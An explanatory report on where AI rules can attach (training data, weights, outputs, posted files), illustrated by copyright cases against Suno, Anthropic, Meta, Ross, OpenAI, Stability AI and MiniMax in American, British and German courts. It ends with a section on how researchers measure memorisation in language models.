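# Where to attach AI rules: training data, model weights or generated outputs

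## Training data, weights and outputs: what a rule can attach to

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or other material on request. A developer builds one by running software over a very large collection of examples, the training data, until the program can produce similar material. This process sets a long list of numbers called the weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run it. The model's output is whatever it produces in response to a request, such as a paragraph, a picture, a voice or a biological sequence.

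A government that wants to prevent a harm from AI can forbid developers to train on certain records, restrict the finished model's weights, or punish people for certain outputs. A rule's enforcement point is the stage at which it applies and at which the state can punish a breach. Public debate tends to blur these stages, and the press groups laws on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems together as AI legislation. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers.

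### One song through the chain

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides the making of an output into eight stages: the creative work, its conversion into data, the assembly of a dataset, training, fine-tuning, deployment, generation, and alignment, in which developers adjust the system based on what it produces. "Forever Young", a hit by the German band Alphaville, has been through most of them. In January 2025 GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, sued the American company Suno in Munich over six songs, including this one. Suno's service turns a short text request into a finished song. The two sides agree on most of the facts, so the song's path through the stages is unusually easy to follow.

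The recording starts on YouTube, where anyone can hear it but a technical lock, the "rolling cipher", protects the file. Suno got past the lock by stream-ripping, or saving a stream as a file, according to *GEMA v. Suno*, a case summary by the law firm CMS. Suno then had its own copy, which no outsider could see. In August 2024, answering a separate lawsuit by American record labels, the company described its training data as essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet, and named no source. It told the labels about YouTube the following May but formally admitted using it only in a September 2026 filing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. In that filing, Suno's lawyers described the training process as "invisible to the public".

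The copy became one of "tens of millions" of recordings. Suno attached descriptive information to the songs and trained its model on them in the United States, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*, another law firm's account. European law's rule for this step is the text and data mining exception, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Suno relied on it as one of several defences, despite a general reservation of rights and notices on YouTube. Owners who cannot check whether a developer respects their opt-out get little protection from it.

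Training produces weights rather than recordings, but a model sometimes retains particular items closely enough that a user can get them back out. Researchers call this memorisation, and European courts have begun to rule on whether a memorised song is a copy. Suno says its model holds only mathematical patterns. It still controls the weights, although they are on servers in Germany. Outsiders cannot inspect them, and inspection would not help much because nobody can read a melody from a list of numbers, so the practical test is to prompt the model for the song.

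DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) describes how GEMA gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, with no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and got back songs very similar to the originals. Outputs are the first stage after YouTube at which an outsider can hear anything, and they can be heard in whichever country the user is in. Suno blamed the prompts for the similarity. In July 2026 the Munich court largely sided with GEMA, on the training in the United States as well as on the model and the outputs in Germany, according to the press release translated by the law firm Reed Smith. The judgment was not final when delivered.

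(A chatbot might have found the lyrics another way, by retrieval: fetching a document at the moment of the request so that the model can use it in its answer. Then the text comes from a live source, and removing it from the training data would change nothing.)

Last, the user may post the song. Suno's users make roughly 7 million tracks a day, of which about 75,000, or 1%, reach streaming services, according to DW's report. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, announced in July 2026 that fully AI-generated tracks made up half of its new uploads, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. Posted tracks are public, but few listeners can tell that a machine made them. Deezer runs its own detection software and has excluded more than 42 million such tracks from its recommendations, as Wendel (2026) reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter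 content*. Two other techniques depend on whoever makes the file to apply them. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the output that software can recognise, and provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of how it was made and edited.

Real systems are more complicated than the route of one song suggests. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) describes stages that can "branch, recombine, loop, repeat, and feed back into each other". An AI-generated track on a streaming service, for example, can easily end up in another developer's training dataset.

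### Hosted and open-weight models

Suno hosts its model, so users reach it only through the company's servers, where the company can filter requests, log them and cut people off. In September 2026, for instance, Suno began to limit subscribers to 20 or 60 downloads a month, depending on the plan, and free users to seven in total. A court that wants Suno to stop generating "Forever Young" can send an order to the company, which has the means to comply.

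The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-weight music model that runs on a home computer with less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. In blind comparisons, listeners placed it between versions 4.5 and 5 of Suno. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A few songs are enough for it to pick up a style. Somebody could do this with "Forever Young" at home, and there would be no operator to notice.

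A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can remove the file from its own page, but anyone who already has the file can run it offline, copy it and post it elsewhere, and the developer cannot update or disable those copies. Built-in safeguards are not much help either. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways to control models during use and concluded that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, while controls on the platforms around it can survive. A government that wants to restrict open weights therefore has to act before release, often on a forecast of harm rather than evidence of it, which is the source of much of the dispute over open weights.

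### Three tests

A good enforcement point for one harm can be a poor one for another. Three questions help to tell them apart.

A breach is observable if an outsider can detect it without the developer's help. LawAI's primer points out that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and where nobody can observe compliance, the state has to rely on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. GEMA could produce its evidence on the outputs by typing prompts, but the evidence on the ripping came from Suno.

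Once people can download a model, a filter on the company's server doesn't affect the copies they run themselves. A rule on training data still has an effect if the developer followed it, because a model that never learned from a song has no copy of it to reproduce, wherever it runs. However, someone else can add the missing material by fine-tuning the model.

Under the principle of territoriality, a country's law governs acts done on its territory, and Suno argued on this basis that a Munich court had no say over training in the United States. A state can reach a foreign developer more easily towards the output end of the chain, where there are local users and local streaming services. Even if Suno had kept its weights in America, GEMA would still have received the near-copies in Germany. LawAI warns that developers can avoid rules on training data by using offshore brokers or scraping beyond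 the state's reach.

### What a court or regulator can order

The enforcement point also settles which remedies are available.

| Point | Remedies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Payment or a licence; deletion of the dataset | The trained model survives the loss of its data |
| Weights | Withdrawal of the model; a model deletion order | Downloaded copies stay in use |
| Output | A filter on requests or results; damages | Needs an operator, so a hosted model |
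| Posted file | Takedown; a label; exclusion from recommendations | Comes after publication, file by file |

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy a model it built from unlawfully held data. It is the harshest item in the table. LawAI notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has used it in egregious cases of data misuse.

Damages can also be severe, depending on how a court calculates them. The American labels want up to $150,000 for each of 560 recordings, or $84 million at most. Suno says that any infringement was innocent and that the court could award as little as $200 a work, or $112,000 in all. The judge refused, for now, to let the labels add another 61,026 recordings, which would have raised the maximum by about $9 billion. According to Suno's answer, the labels do not appear to claim that its outputs infringe their recordings.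 Suno therefore faces a case in Massachusetts about how it obtained and used its training data, and a case in Munich, over much the same conduct, about data, weights and outputs. Meanwhile, negotiation has led to something close to a withdrawal of its existing models. Suno has signed licences with Warner Music Group and BMG, and in August 2026 it said it would retire all its earlier models once new ones, developed with the music industry, came out.

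### Rules around the chain

Rules can also attach to things other than training data, weights and outputs. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped AI development from public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and investors. Many of them can stop a harm without handling a dataset or a model.

Cloud companies rent out the computers on which most developers train and run their models. They already meter what each customer uses and can cut a customer off at once, and a government can require them to check who their customers are. Sites that host models for download can refuse to carry one, although this does nothing about the copies already out. Social platforms can label or remove what people post. Physical suppliers matter where the harm needs materials, since a person with a recipe for a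 pathogen still has to buy the ingredients. For a model that anyone can download, these companies may be most of what a rule can still reach, and even then there are gaps, since a model on someone's own computer needs no cloud company.

Rules become less precise the further they are from the harm itself. Limits on chips or computing power affect medical research as well as weapons work, which is why LawAI calls interventions early in the chain blunt. Later interventions are more precise, but they require someone to monitor a great many individual uses. No one has complete information, either. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the flaws of their models but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but not the flaws.

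### Uses, models or companies

Behind these choices lies a broader argument, conducted mostly over the most powerful general-purpose models, about what AI regulation should take as its object.

Supporters of regulating uses point out that the same ability can do good and harm. A model that writes phishing emails also writes honest marketing copy, and nobody can tell the difference by examining the model. They think the law should pursue the person who commits the fraud, whatever tool they used, and leave the toolmaker alone. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in the answer, adds that past laws regulated browsers and websites rather than the technical protocols beneath them, and that heavy duties on developers would favour the largest companies. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can and already do regulate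 domestic applications, but that at the global frontier of development they face a verification problem unlike that of earlier dual-use technologies. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) goes further and recommends that regulators consider the entire chain of risk behind a given use, including safeguards that don't involve AI. One difficulty with regulating uses is that there are so many of them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examined a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on areas such as hiring. They concluded that it could plausibly have covered a small firm that advertised a job on social media. They also note that a user can do little about a model's tendency to deceive, since that tendency would arise in training.

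Supporters of rules for the most capable models reply that some dangers are too large to leave until someone misuses them, and that a few developers are far easier to supervise than millions of users. They usually identify the dangerous models by the amount of computation used in training. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say that this amount closely tracks capability for a given type of model, that officials can measure and verify it, and that a threshold based on it automatically spares small developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. But training computation has become a less reliable guide to capability. In September 2024, the month in which California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it has more computing time to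 work on each question, and a much smaller version that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ansari lists other ways round a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. Direct tests for dangerous abilities cannot simply replace a threshold because, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) observed, a tester cannot foresee what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential case for regulating the most capable models, acknowledged that if millions of people rather than a handful of companies could build them, more of the effort might have to go into regulating use.

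Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop AI. They compare AI development to banking, where the danger lies in a firm's daily conduct, rather than to medicines, which do not become riskier after shipment because of something the maker does. A developer may let a rival state steal an algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together that no threshold would catch individually. A rule about models would not cover these risks. Their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Officials can track spending more easily than the properties of a model, and a spending threshold gives developers no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, as a threshold based on those abilities would. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025,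 also place their duties on large frontier developers.

A spending trigger is meant to exempt small developers. The proposal covers only the novel risks of the most advanced systems; according to the proposal, fraud and child abuse images are already illegal. Copying a song is a different problem. The paper on ACE-Step 1.5, a music model, lists seven authors, and anyone with a home computer can run the model.

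## Lawsuits over training data in the United States: books, news and Westlaw

American authors, news outlets and music companies have brought dozens of lawsuits over training data, including the record labels' case against Suno, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The United States has no text and data mining exception, so developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows copying without permission when the copying is, on balance, fair.

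Judges weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. In the AI cases, most of the argument is about purpose and market. To assess purpose, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work rather than simply replacing it. Each ruling depends on its own facts. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

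### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million book files from pirate sources, mostly the "shadow libraries" Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), which give away books without permission. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the digital copies in a permanent central library and drew on that library for training.

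In June 2025 Judge William Alsup treated Anthropic's model training and its book library as separate uses. He held that training was fair use because the model learned from the books to write something different. The authors did not accuse Claude of giving users copies of their books, because the company ran a filter between the model and the public, and this helped Anthropic. Scanning books it had paid for was also fair use, but keeping a pirated library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) put this split in its headline. The infringement he found has little to do with AI, since a company that had downloaded the same files for its staff to read would also have been liable.

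Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of a whole class of copyright owners, which raised the amount at stake. At the maximum of $150,000 a work, the 482,460 works eventually listed could in theory have cost Anthropic $72 billion. It settled within weeks for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before fees. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the deal on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

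Under the settlement, Anthropic has to destroy the pirated copies but not its models. Some objectors wanted the court to delete the models too, but Martínez-Olguín answered that this went beyond the settlement's terms. Anthropic had told the court that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The Associated Press (2026) nevertheless reported that the company was paying for the use of pirated books to train Claude, which is wrong by Anthropic's account. The owners gave up their claims over past copying and training but kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

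The list of books came from the shadow libraries' own catalogues of pirated files. The authors' side could match the entries to commercial book data and to registrations at the US Copyright Office. A book qualified if it had an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, an ASIN, and the copyright owner had registered it within five years of publication. Registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. After these filters and the removal of duplicates, roughly one work remained for every fifteen files.

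Most of the world's publishers have no reason to register a book with the US Copyright Office. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, and the British publisher Watkins Media were among those who asked the judge to widen the list of books covered by the class action. The judge refused, noting that owners of unlisted books can still sue on their own. But without a timely registration, they usually cannot claim the statutory damages that made the class action worth bringing.

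### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries to train Llama, its family of open-weight models. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative but, unlike Alsup, did not treat the pirated downloads as a separate wrong, because their purpose was the training.

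The authors lost on market harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce passages of their books, but even prompts designed to extract text got no more than about 50 words. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, and the court record showed that Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to LibGen. Chhabria considered this argument circular because any fair use deprives the owner of a fee for that use. If the lost fee counted as harm, the owner would always win on this point.

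Chhabria thought a different argument was much stronger, though the authors had barely made it. A model trained on novels can dilute the market by producing any number of competing novels, even if they copy no lines from existing books. Chhabria expected this argument to defeat fair use in many cases. He stressed that his decision bound only the thirteen authors and did not mean Meta's training was lawful. Alsup had dismissed the market dilution argument two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

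If Chhabria is right about market dilution, copyright owners could challenge that harm only by objecting to the training, because the competing books a model generates would not individually infringe. Even a successful challenge would not have recalled the copies of Llama already downloaded.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The third case is older and involves simpler technology. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers that answered plain-language questions with relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. Thomson Reuters owns the rival service Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross asked for a licence to train on Westlaw content, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

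Ross then paid the company LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the passage graded "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the trial court, compared the wording of 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the opinions. He found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes.

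Bibas ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide most of the case. He later changed his mind and rejected fair use in his *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor. He also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, an argument that Chhabria called circular four months later.

The appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the result on 29 September 2026, in the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote, "In truth, this is no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Ross pointed out that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to a customer. The court regarded training as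 an intermediate step towards a rival product, and the use as "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had already closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

| | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot, hosted | Language model, open-weight | Search engine, not generative |
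| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence given | No |
| Competition from the product | Not a harm that counts | Could be decisive, but unproved | Direct competitor |
| Lost fees for training licences | Did not count | Did not count | Counted by the trial judge |
| Pirated sources | A separate infringement | Part of the training | Not at issue |

### Does Ross carry over to chatbots?

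The appeals court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected someone to test the reach of its reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. The main cases against OpenAI are in New York, and those against Anthropic and Meta were in California.

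Ross's search engine quoted only public court opinions, so it could not reproduce anyone's headnotes, whereas a chatbot sometimes recites its training data. Ross lost despite this cleaner record on outputs. A chatbot developer has a stronger argument about purpose, however. Ross's tool had a single purpose, the same as Westlaw's, while a chatbot drafts emails, writes code and explains physics, so its developer can argue more convincingly that it made something new out of a newspaper archive. Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (2025), a law professor's commentary on the trial ruling, calls the distinction between Ross's tool and generative AI "murky" and criticizes Bibas for ignoring comparable cases, such as those on plagiarism detection, in which courts had approved copying by software that never shows the text to readers.

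Rights holders want the broad reading, as the title of Madigan's (2026) commentary, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, shows. Madigan's organisation, the Copyright Alliance (2026), cited the ruling in a brief it filed against OpenAI in October. It also answers the charge of circularity by pointing to an existing market for training licences, including the New York Times's deal with Amazon and OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer. Because OpenAI has already paid for such licences, a judge would find it harder to dismiss the fees as hypothetical.

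Not every authors' group welcomed the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a phrase when its idea can be expressed in only a few ways, as may be true of a one-sentence summary of a legal rule.

### How the plaintiffs found out

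Copyright owners have to learn about copying before they can sue over it, and at first some developers disclosed what they had used. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI published the Pile, a collection of training text, and described its parts. One part, Books3, held nearly 200,000 pirated books. Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model in February 2023, and later that year The Atlantic put up a search page where authors could look for their own names. Silverman and others sued Meta in July 2023. Days later Meta published its paper on Llama 2, which said only that the training data came from publicly available sources. Voluntary disclosure had become a legal risk, which is one reason the EU has made some disclosure compulsory.

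After that, plaintiffs depended on discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The Bartz complaint was about Books3 because that was what outsiders could see. Discovery revealed the much larger LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. Alsup then left Books3 out of the class because its files had no adequate catalogue data, so the settlement paid nothing for the dataset that had prompted the lawsuit. In Kadrey, discovery produced internal messages, including one in which an engineer said that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right.

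Discovery is a powerful but expensive way to observe training data. The authors' lawyers in Bartz had worked about 22,500 hours by December 2025, according to the Northern District of California. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data on computers OpenAI had set up when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results. Plaintiffs must also file a plausible complaint before they can get discovery, and that takes some outside evidence.

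Ross is an exception because the copying happened on Westlaw, the owner's own service. LegalEase took the headnotes through a Westlaw account, and Thomson Reuters noticed the unusual traffic. Thomson Reuters sued LegalEase in 2018 and Ross in 2020.

### Twenty million conversations

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model with prompts that no ordinary reader would write. Only OpenAI could know how often its customers received copied articles, because only OpenAI had their conversations.

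In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. That duty ended in September. Meanwhile the news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant results. In November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

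OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that the people who wrote them were not parties to it. Wang thought the safeguards were sufficient: sampling from tens of billions of conversations, removing personal details, and a court order restricting who could read them. She also reasoned that conversations without news text were relevant because they bear on OpenAI's claim that copying is rare. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

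The privacy objection has some merit. Software can remove names and telephone numbers, but a long account of a divorce or an illness may still identify the person who wrote it. However, OpenAI's alternative would have let it choose the evidence in its own case. If the model had been open-weight, like Llama, there would have been no central log to dispute.

Stein now has to decide whether OpenAI can win without a trial. The Copyright Alliance's brief opposes OpenAI's motions for summary judgment. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by a technology industry association on 3 November, argues for fair use and calls these cases the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

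### A defendant in Shanghai

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Ross all had to defend themselves in American courts. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company, in federal court in Los Angeles. MiniMax's service, Hailuo AI, makes short videos on request, and the studios showed clips it had generated from brief prompts of characters such as Darth Vader. They accused MiniMax of training on their films without permission and of using their characters to advertise the service.

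The Munich court even applied US fair use law to Suno's American training. For the studios, as for GEMA, outputs are easier to sue over than training, since Hailuo had users in the United States. Proof of the training is much harder to get because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. Discovery exposed Anthropic's library, but it may produce very little in the studios' case.

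Collecting damages would also be difficult, because a Chinese court need not enforce an American judgment. The studios have leverage because MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025. An American judge can order a hosted service to block certain characters or stop serving American users, and app stores and payment companies in the United States have reason to respect the order. The suit was still pending when MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

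## European courts on models trained abroad: Getty, GEMA and Like Company

In the best-known European cases, copyright owners sued in Britain or Germany over models that developers had trained in the United States. Copyright law is territorial, so training falls mainly under the law of the country where it happens, as Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. The owners therefore have to find a copy or use in the country where they sue, or persuade the judges to apply American law.

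### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers. In January 2023 it sued Stability AI, a London company, over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The model was trained on captioned web images from a vast list compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. Getty said millions of its photographs were among them.

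Getty's simplest claim was that Stability had copied the photographs in Britain to train the model. Stability would have had a weak defence, since Britain's text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. But Stability said the training had run on Amazon's computers in the United States, and in 2023 it asked the judge, Joanna Smith, to throw the claim out before trial. She refused because evidence about the location might still emerge. None did, and Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial in June 2025.

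Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs at the same time. Stability had blocked the prompts Getty used to generate pictures resembling its own, so a court order would have added little. Smith did find that a few generated images infringed trade marks, because they carried imitations of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock print across their previews.

Getty's remaining claim concerned the weights, which people in Britain could download. British law forbids dealing in an "infringing copy", and it treats an article from abroad as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops people from importing pirated books and records. Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion, because making the weights had involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. On this view, it didn't matter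 whether the finished weights contained any of the photographs.

In November 2025 Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be something intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not contain Getty's photographs and never had. In an earlier English case, the memory chip of a games console counted as an infringing copy, but only because it briefly held a pirated game.

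Both readings have awkward consequences. Under Getty's, a dictionary whose editors had photocopied novels abroad to collect examples might become an infringing copy even if it quoted none of them. Under Smith's, a developer can do all its copying in a country with lenient law and then sell the result in Britain. The music industry has warned that developers will move their training offshore for this reason.

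Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for the week of 9 November 2026. The appeal is narrow, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. Getty has given up its claims about training and outputs, so the judges can't use the case to decide whether training in Britain is lawful.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

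A week after Smith's ruling, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and a children's song about Christmas baking. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song in simple prompts and received them largely intact.

The judges concluded from ChatGPT's outputs that the model's weights had to contain the lyrics. OpenAI had the lyrics in its training data, ChatGPT reproduced them, and they were too long and complex for coincidence. OpenAI replied that its models store only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The judges did not think it mattered that the lyrics existed only as probabilities, since EU law covers copies made "by any means and in any form".

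OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, defined as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and correlations. The judges accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a dataset. They held that it does not cover lyrics that stay in the finished model, because keeping them is not analysis and deprives the songwriter of income. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because users' prompts had not shaped the words. OpenAI has appealed.

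### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA's case against OpenAI concerned the model and its outputs. In its judgment against Suno on 31 July 2026, the same chamber of the court also addressed training done in the United States. The findings on outputs, weights and training rest on different reasoning, so any one of them could be overturned on appeal while the others stand.

Before considering infringement, the judges had to decide whether copyright protected each of the six compositions. They listened to the songs in the courtroom and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert, reasoning that they were themselves part of the public familiar with music.

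As evidence on outputs, GEMA had repeated identical prompts between four and 176 times per song and documented the results most similar to the originals. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the copies. The judges answered that the prompts were simple and that Suno's training data and model design had caused the copies, according to Simmons & Simmons. They also denied Suno the protection that EU law gives to neutral hosting services.

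GEMA did lose one claim because of the number of attempts needed. The right of "making available" applies when people can reach a work at a time they choose, and the judges doubted that this describes a song that can take 176 attempts to generate. GEMA won instead under the broader right of communication to the public, because Suno had offered the songs to a large audience, even if few people would ever have generated them.

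The judges found that the weights of versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained the six songs in reproducible form. The model was on servers in Germany, so German law applied. It was enough that someone could perceive the songs indirectly, by running the music generator. The text and data mining exception did not apply, for the same reason as in the OpenAI case. It also covers only works the developer accessed lawfully, and Suno had bypassed YouTube's technical lock.

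To reach their finding on training, the judges also had to establish jurisdiction over copying in America and decide which law applied. They had jurisdiction because GEMA is a collecting society, and a German statute lets such a society bring all its claims against one infringer before one court. An individual songwriter would need another basis for jurisdiction. The judges applied American copyright law because the EU's Rome II regulation calls for the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, even if that country is outside the EU.

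The judges researched American law themselves, partly in the library of a Max Planck Institute in Munich, and decided that all four fair use factors counted against Suno. They found that the use was not transformative because the outputs closely resembled the originals, and they treated bypassing YouTube's copy protection as evidence of bad faith. As evidence of market harm, they cited YouTube tutorials that teach people to make covers of famous songs with Suno. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, they also noted that Judge Alsup had said in Bartz v. Anthropic that the result would have been different if the outputs there had infringed.

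This is the most contestable part of the judgment. The judges assessed copying in the United States largely by the outputs GEMA obtained from the service in Germany. An American judge could still rule that the same training is fair use, and American law would then allow Suno to do training in the United States that a German court has forbidden.

The court ordered Suno to stop training on the six songs in the United States, storing them in its model and offering them to the public. Suno must also disclose its uses since 1 July 2023 and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated. American law leaves such disclosure requests to discovery, which has no equivalent in German procedure, so the judges relied on the good faith clause of the German civil code. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish its operative part in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich newspaper, at Suno's expense.

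The judgment was not final when the court delivered it, because Suno could still appeal. Even if the judgment stands, the order about American training will be hard to enforce. American courts don't have to enforce it, and nobody outside Suno can see whether its next model is trained on "Daddy Cool". GEMA would have to prompt that model to look for evidence.

### How researchers measure memorisation

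GEMA's count of 4 to 176 attempts is a rough measure of how well a model has memorized a song. Researchers have a better measure for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the weights are public, a researcher can supply the first 50 tokens of a passage from a book and read off the probability of each of the next 50 without generating any text. The product of these 50 probabilities is the chance that the model would continue the passage word for word.

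In a 2025 study of books in open-weight models, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues paid particular attention to passages with a probability above one half. This is a demanding standard. For the probabilities of a passage's 50 tokens to multiply to more than 0.5, their geometric mean has to exceed 0.5^(1/50), or about 0.986. Their ordinary average has to exceed 0.986 too, because it is never lower than the geometric mean.

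The probability is far lower for text that a model has not memorised. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of one half, which would be high for a novel, the whole passage would have a probability of about one in 10^15.

The study found that most models had not memorised most books. But by this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, and only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The low figure for Kadrey's novel is roughly consistent with how little text the plaintiffs could extract in that case. A plaintiff with a famous book would have had much better evidence.

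The same arithmetic applies to Munich's numbers. If a model returns a passage with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get it. A passage at the one-half threshold takes two attempts. One that takes 176 has a probability of about 0.6%, which for a 50-token passage means an average token probability (again the geometric mean) of about 0.90, still far above chance. Longer passages are less likely to be returned at the same average token probability. At 0.986 per token, a 500-token passage has a probability of about one in a thousand.

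Songs are not text, so this is only an analogy. A listener judges a melody by resemblance, and GEMA chose the closest results from each series, so 176 is not a clean estimate of 1/p. GEMA also supplied the full original lyrics, which most users would not do. Still, needing many attempts doesn't rule out memorisation. It mainly shows how rarely an ordinary user would encounter the copy, which is why the number mattered to the making-available claim and not to the finding on weights.

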